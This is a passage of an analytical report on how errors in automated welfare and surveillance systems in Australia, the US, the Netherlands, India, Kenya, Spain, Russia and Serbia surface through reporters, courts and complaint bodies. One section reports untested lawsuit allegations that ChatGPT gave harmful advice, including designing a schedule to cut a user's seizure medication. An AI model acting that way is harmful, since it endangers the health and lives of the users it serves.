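Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to show afterwards what they had paid for childcare. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the cost, the tax authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. In a hypothetical case, a parent who had received €10,000 and was missing proof for €200 could have to repay all €10,000.

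From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model that gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and ruled that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The model therefore influenced which parents officials examined, and any small mistake they found could cost those parents their whole benefit under the all-or-nothing rule.

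The best-documented group was several hundred parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2014 the tax authority suspected that agency of fraud and stopped the parents' benefits. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, fought the decisions for years. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the tax authority, warned in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

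In August 2017, the National Ombudsman reported on 232 of these families and called their treatment disproportionately harsh. From 2018, reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated, while the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten pressed ministers for documents. The authority turned out to have treated parents across the country the same way. The official estimate in early 2021 was about 26,000 parents, and the government has since recognised more than 30,000 as victims.

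In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, abandoned the all-or-nothing rule it had upheld for years. A month later a government-appointed committee concluded that the tax authority had shown institutional bias against the Eindhoven parents. The parliamentary inquiry's report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", December 2020) also blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The cabinet resigned the following month.

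### How long each failure took to surface

The *detection delay* is the time between the first harmful decisions and public knowledge of the failure. The table also shows how long the practice lasted.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful decisions | July 2015 | October 2013 | 2014 (Eindhoven group) |
| Public knowledge | December 2016 | About spring 2015 | August 2017 |
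| Detection delay | 17 months | About 18 months | About 3 years |
| Practice stopped | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 |
| First harm to stop | 4 years 4 months | 1 year 10 months | About 5 years |

These delays depend heavily on the starting date. Redden and colleagues date Robodebt from 2016, when it went online, and the public took only five months from then to notice. Human Services had already greatly increased its use of averaging the year before, with little public reaction. The online version reached many more people, who could then find one another.

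The table probably understates the delay in the Dutch scandal. The government's compensation scheme covers benefit decisions going back to 2005, and by that measure the delay was up to 12 years. Even in August 2017, the public learned about only 232 of the tens of thousands of affected families.

Public knowledge of the errors also had very different effects. Michigan's agency stopped its automatic decisions within months of the first lawsuits and television reports. Robodebt continued for 35 months after the public outcry, until November 2019. Those months made up about two thirds of the time since its first harmful decisions.

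### The warning signs already in the files

Human Services measured the error in Robodebt's averaging method before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95 percent differed. That figure includes debts that were only somewhat too high or too low, so it is not the share of people who owed nothing.

Another warning from the pilot was that about 60 percent of the people in it did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. The scheme treated a failure to disprove a debt as grounds for collecting it, so people who did not reply could be told to pay debts calculated from false averages. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it. The inquiry thought that the head was either told the results orally or never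 received them because her staff feared giving her bad news.

Later the department could also have counted its defeats at the tribunal. In 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate, and in 114 it accepted averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department lost on this point in 79 percent of these 545 cases. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so the share of false debts in the whole scheme could have been lower. Still, with a loss rate that high, somebody should have checked the debts of people who had not appealed.

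The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the inquiry's finding that neither department could systematically review tribunal decisions or raise important ones with senior officials. The manager of the appeals branch testified that she had not read the key ruling of March 2017, in which tribunal member Terry Carney explained why averaging was unlawful. The New Daily reports her explanation that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions that the tribunal made each year. That is fewer than three decisions a month per employee. One of the department's lawyers had read Carney's ruling and found no legal error in it. The department did not appeal, which kept the ruling private.

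This happened largely because the government had budgeted for A$4.77 billion in savings from the scheme, and stopping it would have left a shortfall. The scheme ended up saving about A$406 million and costing A$971 million.

The one figure that Human Services published was misleading. In early 2017 it announced that about 80 percent of the first letters sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. That 80 percent included debts calculated from averages, so false debts that people could not disprove were counted as evidence that the system worked. Critics took the figure to mean that the system was wrong in the other 20 percent of cases, but the true error rate might have been much higher and could not be determined from the figure.

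Appeals in Michigan showed signs of a problem. Judges sided with the agency in only 21 percent of non-fraud cases, according to the audit that FOX 17 reported on. The audit also showed a growing backlog of appeals, which peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Its graph began in June 2013, before MiDAS went live, so the agency could have compared the numbers before and after the launch. People who appeal are not typical, but a sudden rise after a new system starts still suggests that the system has changed something. An agency can watch for such a rise with fairly simple statistical tests.

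It is less clear why nobody in Michigan acted on these numbers sooner. Judges decided appeals one at a time, and a ruling for one claimant did not require the agency to examine other cases. The state also had financial reasons to leave the system alone. It had laid off staff to save money when it introduced MiDAS, and *Technology and Public Law* reports that the system brought in more than $60 million in four years.

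Counting overturned decisions would have worked badly in the Netherlands, because the Council of State upheld the authority's harsh all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. With a low reversal rate, the authority would have wrongly appeared to be doing well. A better measure would have been the ratio of the amount reclaimed to the amount the parent had failed to prove, which the authority could have calculated from parents' files. In the invented case above, the authority reclaims €10,000 because the parent failed to prove €200, a ratio of 50 to 1. The authority could also have checked how often its model selected parents without Dutch nationality.

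Officials had reasons not to look for errors. News reports in 2013 about organised benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs had led politicians to demand a tougher approach, and the court rulings made that approach appear lawful. Accepting Palmen's memo would have meant paying compensation and admitting that the authority had treated innocent parents as fraudsters.

### Removing one institution at a time

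Nobody can rerun these events, so what follows is inference from the order in which they happened.

Without the press, Robodebt would still have led to many complaints, and the tribunal would still have rejected averaged debts in private. But Human Services probably would not have suspended part of the scheme in early 2017 or required a manual step before staff used an average. The inquiry found that the minister ordered such changes partly to repair the scheme's public image. Legal aid lawyers were meeting people with false debts, so a lawsuit might still have followed, though perhaps years later. In Michigan, lawyers had seen the problem at hearings, so MiDAS would probably have come to light without reporters. The faulty data import might have stayed hidden, since a newspaper's records request revealed it. The Dutch scandal depended most on the press. Little changed for about a year after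 the Ombudsman's report, and without Trouw and RTL Nieuws the scandal might have remained a dispute about 232 families.

Without the courts, the public would still have known about Robodebt, but the scheme would probably have continued well past 2019. Nearly three years of criticism had not stopped it, and the government sought the Solicitor-General's opinion only after Masterton sued. Michigan's agency might have ended automatic fraud findings anyway, given the press coverage and the backlog, but without the settlement it could more easily have brought them back. A Dutch court stopped the government's fraud-detection program SyRI in 2020. In the benefits scandal, though, the highest Dutch administrative court helped hide the problem for years, because officials could point to its rulings.

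Without the tribunal, Robodebt might have unfolded in much the same way. Carney left the tribunal in September 2017, when the government did not renew his position. The inquiry found too little evidence to conclude that this was meant to prevent scrutiny. In 2018 he published an article arguing that the debts had no legal basis. The article and another tribunal ruling prompted Social Services to ask a law firm for advice, and in August the firm's draft concluded that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the firm but neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

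Watchdogs had mixed effects. Robodebt might have ended sooner if Australia's Ombudsman had never investigated it, because his mistaken conclusion in 2017 gave ministers a ready answer to critics. When he prepared a follow-up report in 2019, the new head of Human Services persuaded him to remove a section on legality. Michigan's audit came too late to stop the automatic decisions, and the failure was already public, so the audit mainly strengthened the official evidence. The Dutch Ombudsman made more of a difference because his report gathered 232 cases that officials could otherwise have treated as separate disputes.

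The Royal Commission began almost three years after Robodebt ended, so it did not affect when the scheme stopped. Without the inquiry, though, Australians might have regarded Robodebt as an honest mistake. They would probably not have learned how many officials had known about the legal advice, or that, before the first demand went out, an internal test had found 95 percent of averaged debts to be wrong.

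If only one institution were missing, each failure would still seem fairly likely to surface, because another institution could often expose it. In many countries, however, several are weak at once. Without a free press or independent courts, the main check on Robodebt would have been a tribunal that ruled in private, where the department lost hundreds of times without changing the scheme.

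## Journalism as a means of detection

In Michigan, a newspaper's records request revealed that MiDAS imported data badly. In the Netherlands, reporters helped turn a dispute about 232 families into a national scandal. Reporters in India and Kenya have since investigated similar systems with less official help, and their work suggests how much openness such reporting needs.

### From a complaint to a published story

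An investigation often starts with a complaint. In the housing example, the mother might write to a newspaper that the office has refused a family with no savings. She wouldn't mention the program, because she has never heard of it. Such complaints come only from people who know that they have lost something, can reach a reporter and are not afraid to complain. A family that depends on the same office for other help may well keep quiet.

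One letter could describe a single clerk's mistake, so the reporter looks for similar cases. Charities and legal aid lawyers often know of some. If ten refused families all have common surnames, the reporter has reason to suspect the name matching. The search can take weeks of travel and phone calls, which a poor newsroom can't pay for. The search is also much harder where the government has closed the charities.

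The reporter then asks the office for records, such as its contract with the developer and its monthly refusal figures. For this to work, there must be a records law with a deadline and somebody who can enforce it. Without enforcement, the office can ignore the request or reply that the program is a trade secret.

Ten families' cases can show that an AI program makes mistakes, but not how often. Measuring that requires analysing data or code, and many newsrooms employ nobody who can. They can still report the families' stories, but the office using the program can dismiss these as exceptions.

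Before publication, the reporter sends the findings to the office and the developer for a reply. Their replies may correct a mistake in the story. Asking for them also gives the operator time to threaten a lawsuit and, under censorship, warns the authorities about the story. An outlet then has to publish the story and bear the consequences, which may include a blocked website or the loss of government advertising.

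### Samagra Vedika in Telangana

India promises subsidised grain to about two thirds of its 1.4 billion people. In the state of Telangana, poor families need a food security card, also called a ration card, to buy it. In 2016 the state began checking eligibility with Samagra Vedika, a program that Posidex Technologies had first built for the Hyderabad police.

Samagra Vedika searches up to 30 government databases for records that seem to belong to the same person. It uses machine learning because the databases spell names and addresses differently. If it finds a car, for example, it tags the family as ineligible. Officials had to supply reasons and evidence only if they disagreed with the result.

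The program matched Bismillah Bee's husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Bee, who is now a widow and peels garlic for a living, had lost her card in 2016. Officials left her renewal application undecided for four years and rejected it in 2021 because of the car. With help from ASEEM, a local non-profit, she found the car's real owner. The officials admitted the error but then told her that her family's income was too high, which was also untrue.

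Al Jazeera published her story in January 2024, and the Pulitzer Center, which funded the investigation, republished it as *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024). The reporting came from The Reporters' Collective, an Indian newsroom that publishes no advertisements. Its reporter Tapasya spent about a year investigating welfare algorithms in several states with Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi.

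The Reporters' Collective never saw the program it investigated in *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. Its reporters asked for the source code and data formats under India's Right to Information Act, but the state refused because the company, Posidex, had "rights over" them. Tapasya describes repeated requests, appeals and visits to offices. Posidex declined an interview. The team relied on more than a dozen interviews, bidding records, and a petition to the Supreme Court that listed about ten wrongly excluded families. They visited three of these families and confirmed the errors.

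Their main figures came from the government and the court case. Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. The government initially called all of these claims fraudulent. Some of the cancellations predate the program, so the total is not a count of the program's decisions.

In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check in the field all 1.9 million cards it had deleted since 2016. The state received 491,899 applications for this check. By July it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent of those processed. The government had said the program linked a house or vehicle to the wrong person in less than 5 percent of cases, and that it had corrected most of these errors.

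The article concludes that the state wrongly rejected at least 7.5 percent of the cards, but that is the approval rate among processed applications. If nobody else had a valid claim, the wrongly deleted cards would number 15,471, or 0.8 percent of the 1.9 million deleted. If the 7.5 percent rate held for all the deleted cards, about 143,000 families would have lost theirs by mistake. The true figure could be anywhere between these two, or higher if officials wrongly turned down some of the applications they checked. An approval also doesn't prove that the program was at fault, since a clerk could have made the error or the family's circumstances could have changed.

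The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown* had reported on the cancellations earlier. One family in the article said that none of their fingerprints had worked at the ration shop and that the dealer had told them only that their card was cancelled. A family with so little information was unlikely to suspect a program that compared databases. The 2024 investigation informed a wide audience about what was responsible for the cancellations, although ASEEM and the petitioners had already worked out much of this.

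Two days after the investigation appeared, South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that the state was still using the system, for new applications. Amnesty International (2024) followed up with a technical study of the system, and one of its researchers called such systems "extremely challenging" to investigate without transparency.

Access to cards has since improved. Deccan Chronicle's *85% Population to be Covered Under Food Security Act* reports that a new state government had distributed 492,395 new cards by July 2025. Officials now check applicants' details door to door, including vehicles and electricity bills, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door*. Such a visit would have shown that Bee had no car. The new checks don't rule out a continuing role for Samagra Vedika, though, because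 the old rules also required physical checks and Bee says nobody came.

### Kenya's health insurance means test

In October 2024 Kenya replaced its public health insurer with the Social Health Authority (SHA). Employees pay 2.75 percent of their wages. About 83 percent of workers are in the informal economy and have no reliable income records, so SHA predicts their household income from a questionnaire that covers details such as their roof, their toilet and whether they own a radio. It charges them 2.75 percent of the predicted income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about US$2.30) a month.

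Many Kenyans complained on social media about premiums they couldn't pay, but their posts could not show whether the formula was biased or merely unpopular. The Kenyan newsroom Africa Uncensored, the Netherlands-based Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian spent more than ten months investigating whether it was biased. Their results appeared in May 2026 in Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) and Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

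The government published a formula in March 2024 without saying which household characteristics went into it. Africa Uncensored requested the details in August 2025, but SHA did not respond until the Ombudsman ordered it to. In November, SHA sent a ten-page document that listed the 43 variables and named the training data, a 2021 survey of 17,000 households, but left out the weight of each variable.

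The missing weights mattered little, because the reporters could get the survey from Kenya's statistics bureau and recalculate them. Lighthouse Reports explains that the model is a linear regression, which multiplies each characteristic by a weight and adds up the results. The reporters fitted one model for towns and one for the countryside on 80 percent of the households, and tested them on the other 20 percent. Among the poorest households, the rebuilt model predicted consumption correctly for 16 percent and overestimated it for 80 percent. It also wrongly placed 39 percent of the households in the poorest two fifths above that group.

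This error follows from the arithmetic of regression, which pulls predictions towards the average. The rebuilt rural model explained 46 percent of the variation in consumption, so a household's prediction reflects, on average, only 46 percent of its distance from the mean. The model works with logarithms, in which this share becomes an exponent. For a rural household that consumes a quarter of the typical amount, the prediction as a share of that amount is roughly

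0.25^0.46 ≈ 0.53.

The model therefore estimates the household's consumption at about twice its true level. For a household that consumes four times the typical amount, it predicts only about 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 times the typical amount, less than half the true figure.

Officials had known of the problem. The reporters obtained an unpublished evaluation by the consultancy IDinsight, finished just before the launch, which called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". They also rebuilt the model with the changes IDinsight had proposed. That version put 47 percent of low-income households in the correct income band, compared with 54 percent for the original.

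David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the reporters that the government had chosen to assess the wealthy correctly even if this meant overcharging the poor. He reasoned that a rich person who pays too little will never report it, while a poor person who pays too much can appeal. Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay her premium while pregnant, appealed through an automated line, which rejected her appeal without giving a reason.

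The reporters did not have SHA's actual model, which may include steps the authority left out of its reply. They also tested their version on survey data, whereas applicants fill in their own forms and may misreport what they own. Academics at three universities reviewed the work. Such models are known to overestimate poor people's means, so the direction of the error is more certain than the exact percentages.

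SHA did not answer the reporters' detailed questions. Days after publication, it defended the tool in a statement saying that 92 percent of informal households had a premium of 850 shillings a month or less (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). That figure doesn't address the criticism, because it leaves out household income. A volunteer who registers families in a poor part of Nairobi told the reporters that most of them get a premium of 650 shillings, which can be a tenth of their income. A family paying a tenth earns 6,500 shillings and should pay the minimum premium of 300, but it pays more than twice that and is still counted in SHA's 92 percent.

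The means test was still in use in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). President William Ruto said that month that 33.7 million people had registered. SHA's report for the period to March 2026 listed 16.81 million principal members, of whom 4.78 million were active contributors. Wrong premiums may explain part of this gap, but some people would probably not pay a correct premium either. In July, Ruto had announced plans to abandon means-tested university funding, and a senator urged him to reconsider the health scheme too, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026).

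The Kenyan team could estimate an error rate for the whole population, while the Telangana team had to take one from a court case. But the Kenyan reporters depended just as much on public institutions. They needed SHA to obey the Ombudsman's order and the statistics bureau to share its data.

### What happens when a newspaper closes

Case studies can't show how operators would have behaved without reporters. Economists' studies of places that lost a newspaper come closer to showing this, but they concern companies and officials in general, not AI systems.

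The closure of a local newspaper might make little difference to corporate violations, because local newspapers have few reporters and depend on advertising from the companies they would have to investigate. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) tested this with 33 closures of US daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015, which affected 1,357 factories, shops and other facilities of listed companies. For each facility, the study compared federal violations in the three years before the closure with those in the three years after. It then subtracted the change over the same period at facilities in places without a closure, a method called *difference-in-differences*.

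After a closure, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent, which suggests that the violations also became more serious. These percentages are rough, because most facilities have no violation in a typical year and the researchers handled the zeros by taking the logarithm of one plus each number.

The increase in violations after newspapers closed was concentrated in counties with only one newspaper and at companies that the press covered heavily. This makes it less likely that a failing local economy both ruined the newspapers and tempted companies to cut corners, because less visible companies faced the same economy. The researchers also found more violations after closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers. These results make it plausible that the closures caused the increase, though 33 closures is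 a small sample.

The study counts only violations that regulators caught. If regulators catch fewer violations when no newspaper alerts them, the true increase was larger. Heese and colleagues also examined toxic releases, a measure that does not depend on a regulator imposing a penalty, and found a rise of about 18 percent across 862 facilities.

The press therefore seems to prevent some misconduct as well as expose it. The earlier funnel table assumes that both countries start with 1,000 failures. If operators take less care when no reporter is watching, the country with the weaker press would start with more failures but still record fewer.

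Research on corruption is less consistent. Matherly and Greenwood (2023), summarised in CJR's *When Local Newspapers Die, Corruption Festers* (2025), found that federal corruption charges in US court districts rose by 6.9 percent after a major daily closed. Data from Brazil showed the same pattern. Online news sites made no meaningful difference. Usher and Kim-Leffingwell, as described by The Journalist's Resource, found no significant link between newspaper employment and corruption prosecutions, but did find one for non-profit newsrooms. Prosecutions are hard to interpret because they can rise when officials commit more crimes or when prosecutors catch more of them.

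### Reporting from abroad and from exile

Foreign newspapers can sometimes pressure an operator when the domestic press cannot. Heese and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, which found that Russian companies improved their governance after negative coverage in the British and American press. A company that wants foreign investors has a reason to care about such coverage, but a welfare office has no investors, and its minister may gain support at home by dismissing a foreign report.

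In Kenya, a foreign newsroom working alone would have missed important evidence. It could have rebuilt a model from the published formula and the survey, but only citizens can request information under Kenya's Access to Information Act, so a Kenyan partner had to request the list of variables. Local reporters also had to find people like Atieno. The foreign partners could contribute analysis and readers abroad, and they would have been harder to silence if the government had tried.

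Exile media are run from abroad by journalists who have left a repressive country. These journalists know the language and the officials, and their own government can't easily arrest them. But they can't visit a ration shop or complain to an ombudsman, agencies at home have little reason to answer them, and people who talk to them may face prosecution. They are probably best at publishing leaks. An exile newsroom could have published the IDinsight report as easily as one in Nairobi, but it would have had far more trouble finding a hundred overcharged families. There seems to be no study of exile media comparable to the one on newspaper closures, so this assessment is inferred from the steps of an investigation.

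Money limits cross-border work too. By the time of the Telangana investigation, at least half a dozen Indian states had adopted algorithms to predict who was eligible for welfare, according to The Reporters' Collective. A year of grant-funded work covered three of them. Grants like this can pay reporters to expose particular systems, but not to check every system each year.

### Which failures become news

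Even the failures that reach the press get very uneven coverage. Richards and colleagues counted 4,743 reports on 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, an average of about five per incident, with a range of 1 to 58.

News coverage tends to follow new products. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) found that robots and self-driving cars were prominent in the database's earlier reports, and that coverage of chatbots and other generative AI surged from 2023. Their student project grouped reports by wording, so it shows only broad trends. Kenya's means test uses a method from the 1990s and might have attracted little interest if the president had not promoted it nationwide.

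Coverage of AI risks also varies by country and political leaning. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on 31,252 English-language articles from six countries. Social, economic and environmental risks were the most common subject overall, but they made up a much smaller share of coverage in Indian and Israeli outlets than in outlets from the other four countries. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, and left-leaning outlets wrote most about social, economic and environmental risks. The sample includes only articles that were free to read, and the risks journalists discuss are not necessarily failures that have happened.

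An absurd error also makes a better news story than a moderate one. A widow too poor to own a car lost her food because she was wrongly recorded as owning one. In Haryana, officials recorded Dhuli Chand as dead while he was alive and stopped his pension, and he had to stage a stunt to get the record corrected. An income estimate that is 30 percent too high is less newsworthy, although errors like that may affect many more families.

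People notice some failures more easily because they happen in front of them. Since July 2025, women and children in an Indian nutrition scheme for 47.3 million people have had to pass a face scan to collect rations, and a mother can tell when her scan fails. The Indian outlet Decode, in reporting supported by the Pulitzer Center, found that by the end of the year nearly half of those eligible were not receiving rations. Failed scans explain only part of that shortfall.

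People almost never complain about errors in their favour, as Khaoya pointed out. The rebuilt Kenyan model underestimated the consumption of more than 60 percent of the wealthiest households, so they would pay too little. The reporters could measure this only because they tested the model on a sample of all households, including those with no reason to contact a newspaper.

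## Courts and complaint bodies

A judge can order an office to hand over records that a reporter can only ask for. Courts also help detect failures by gathering scattered complaints into one case. In the housing example, each family knows only about its own refusal. A lawyer who represents forty refused families can compare their letters, notice how many of the families have common surnames, and ask the judge for the program's matching records.

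### What a court case requires

The family must know that somebody made a decision about them before they can complain. They learn this from a refusal letter, but they may never find out if the program only puts their name on a list of households to investigate.

They also need to suspect that the program made a mistake. A lawyer who disputes only the reason given in the letter will ask for the family's own file, which may not show how the program matched the father with another man.

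Somebody then has to pay for the lawsuit. If the allowance is worth €2,400 a year and a lawsuit costs €10,000, the family would be unwise to sue alone, even with a strong case. If 400 families share a joint case that costs €100,000, each pays €250, but this requires a law that allows joint claims and a lawyer or charity willing to organise them.

To have *standing*, the right to bring a case, the family must usually also prove that the decision affected them personally. The judge must be free to rule against the government, and the office must then obey the ruling. An office can also avoid a ruling by conceding to the one family that sues, much as the Australian government recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt within days of her Robodebt lawsuit.

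### SyRI in the Netherlands

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch government program that linked data from many agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It could use 17 categories of data, including work, tax and housing. It gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs, and flagged anyone above a set threshold as a potential hit. Analysts then removed false hits and sent reports on the remaining people to the agencies that had asked for the search.

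In March 2018 several civil society groups and two writers sued the Dutch State over SyRI. The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), shows how secrecy can block individual claims. The court turned the two writers away because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data. Hardly anyone could have shown this, since the law did not require the government to tell people that SyRI had used their data, or even that they had been reported as a risk. The case went ahead because Dutch law lets interest groups sue on behalf of the public.

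The State refused to disclose the warning signs or the full risk model, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree. The court did not order further disclosure, but found that it could not check this description or whether the program discriminated against poor people or immigrants. In February 2020 it struck down the rules behind SyRI, largely because outsiders could not verify how the program worked. Human Rights Watch (2020) noted that without this information, people under suspicion could hardly challenge a decision to investigate them.

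The lawsuit did bring out some facts. The State explained the points and the threshold, and confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". According to Privacy First's *SyRI risk profiling*, Rotterdam and several other municipalities stopped using the program in 2019 under pressure from the case, although Privacy First was one of the claimants and has a reason to credit the lawsuit. But the court ended the program without finding out how often it made mistakes, and the public never learned how many people SyRI had wrongly reported.

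### BOSCO in Spain

BOSCO is a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills in Spain. It applies rules that people wrote and does not learn from data. An electricity company enters an applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a green or a red flag without giving reasons. The company has to follow the result.

Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom, had built a website that helped people apply. It received dozens of calls from people whom BOSCO had wrongly refused, according to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for the program's specifications, test results and source code.

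The ministry did not answer, so Civio complained to Spain's transparency council, which handles disputes over public records. In less than three months the council ruled that Civio should get everything except the code. The design documents Civio obtained showed that BOSCO was refusing people who qualified. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* gives the example of a widowed pensioner who applied under the income test. If she earned too much to pass it, BOSCO would reject her automatically, even if she still qualified because of her status. More than half a million people had been refused by mid-2019, though nobody knows how many refusals were wrong.

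Getting the code took far longer. Civio went to court in 2019 and lost twice, and the two courts ordered it to pay €3,500 in costs, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024). The government's technical expert had warned that attackers could study the code for weaknesses, break into tax and social security databases, and use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

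In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ruled for Civio in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*. The judges accepted that releasing code can create security risks, but reasoned that designers can generally foresee and reduce them. They also gave weight to the fact that BOSCO decides on a social benefit without explaining its answers. In 2019, by contrast, France's highest administrative court ruled against publishing an algorithm that a university used to select students, according to AlgorithmWatch.

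Civio reported that the government still had not handed over the code at the end of 2025. Civio also counted 1,266 transparency rulings that Spanish public bodies had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025.

The known errors in BOSCO therefore came to light through documents that Civio got through the transparency council, not through its victory in court. The code might reveal more errors. The ruling should help the next person who asks for a program's code, but it does not restore anyone's discount. As El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* explains, each person BOSCO refused has to challenge that refusal separately, through consumer complaint procedures.

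### Chatbot lawsuits in the United States

In the chatbot cases, evidence often comes first from the victim's family, who may find the conversations on a phone or computer. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a suit that a mother filed against OpenAI in June 2026 over her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law, a legal organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against the company, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The same month, the attorney general of Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). No court has yet tested these allegations.

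Such suits can reveal a cause nobody would otherwise have looked for. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another October case, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medicine that controlled her seizures. If nobody had found the conversation, her death might have looked like an ordinary result of epilepsy.

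A lawsuit can also uncover records that only the developer holds. In US cases, each side must give the other relevant documents before trial, a procedure called *discovery*. These could include internal test results, staff warnings, or messages that safety software had flagged. In a separate copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. A random sample of that size could show how often a given kind of harmful answer occurs, which a single family's transcript cannot. But discovery material often goes only to the lawyers and their experts, and a settlement before trial may keep it out of public view.

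The woman with epilepsy was a Chinese national, and her parents sued in California, where OpenAI is based. Suing in the US may help people whose own courts are weak when the developer is American and its product harmed them directly. It would do little for the family in the housing example, because the local office made the decision and holds the files. US judges can also decline a case they think belongs in another country's courts.

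### Glukhin v. Russia

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of his protest online and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for not giving notice of his demonstration.

Glukhin believed the police had used face recognition to identify him from the pictures and then find him in the metro, but he couldn't prove it. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology or to show those records to the person concerned. The Russian courts upheld the fine. In 2020 a Moscow court also dismissed a wider challenge to the city's face recognition, brought by the activist Alyona Popova and the politician Vladimir Milov.

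Glukhin took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The Russian government did not explain how else the police could have identified him so quickly, and it did not clearly deny using face recognition. The court concluded that the police had used it. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (July 2023), it found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages.

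Russia had stopped being a party to the Convention in September 2022. The court could still rule because the events took place earlier, but by then Russia had passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments. The case therefore produced a public finding about how Moscow's police used face recognition, but was unlikely to change what they did. Later victims can't bring such a case because the court has no power over events after Russia's departure.

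In both this case and SyRI, the judges counted a government's silence against it. This approach can work where the operator keeps no records or will not release them, but it needs a claimant who already suspects the technology was used. Glukhin had reason to suspect it, because the police had found him so quickly and Moscow's cameras were widely known. The housing family has no such clue. The technology had also identified Glukhin correctly. Someone the police stopped because of a false match and released an hour later would have less evidence to show a court.

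### Serbia's welfare registry

Serbia has a constitutional court and an active civil society, but political pressure on its institutions has led many researchers to class it as a hybrid between democracy and autocracy. In March 2022 it introduced the Social Card registry, which gathers data from state databases about people who receive or apply for welfare, and alerts social workers to information that may affect a person's right to support. The registry compares data by fixed rules, so it is more like Robodebt than a machine-learning model.

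Errors in such data can cost poor families their income. If a relative sends money for a funeral, for example, the payment may look like undeclared earnings. Amnesty International studied the registry in 2023 and found that it had worsened poverty, especially among Roma and people with disabilities.

The A 11 Initiative, a Belgrade non-profit that gives legal help to poor people, asked the Constitutional Court to review the law behind the registry. Standing was easier to establish than in the SyRI case, because anyone in Serbia may propose such a review. But the court can decide whether to open a review and has little reason to act quickly. It had not ruled by the end of 2023, and the registry stayed in use.

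Constitutional review is also a limited way to find errors, because judges compare a law with the constitution and can do this without seeing any family's file. In Serbia, most of the evidence about errors came from legal aid workers and researchers who met people after they had lost support. The lawsuit helped draw international attention to their findings, but a court delay of this kind can protect an operator almost as well as a ruling in its favour.

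### Ombudsmen, tribunals and hotlines

Complaint bodies are cheaper than courts, and people can usually use them without a lawyer. An ombudsman can often ask an agency for its files and investigate many complaints together. Earlier cases suggest that they are better at obtaining documents and gathering cases than at judging an agency that resists them. Kenya's Ombudsman got reporters the list of variables in the health insurance formula, and the Dutch ombudsman brought 232 families' cases together. In Australia, officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt and then cited his report to defend the scheme. Most ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy, and a government that dislikes their reports can cut their budget or appoint someone more cautious.

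An appeal tribunal has more power over an individual case because it can replace the agency's decision. But as Robodebt showed, an agency can lose hundreds of cases and carry on as before if the rulings are private and nobody has to count them. If a tribunal published its decisions without names, along with the type of error in each, lawyers and reporters could notice when the same error recurred.

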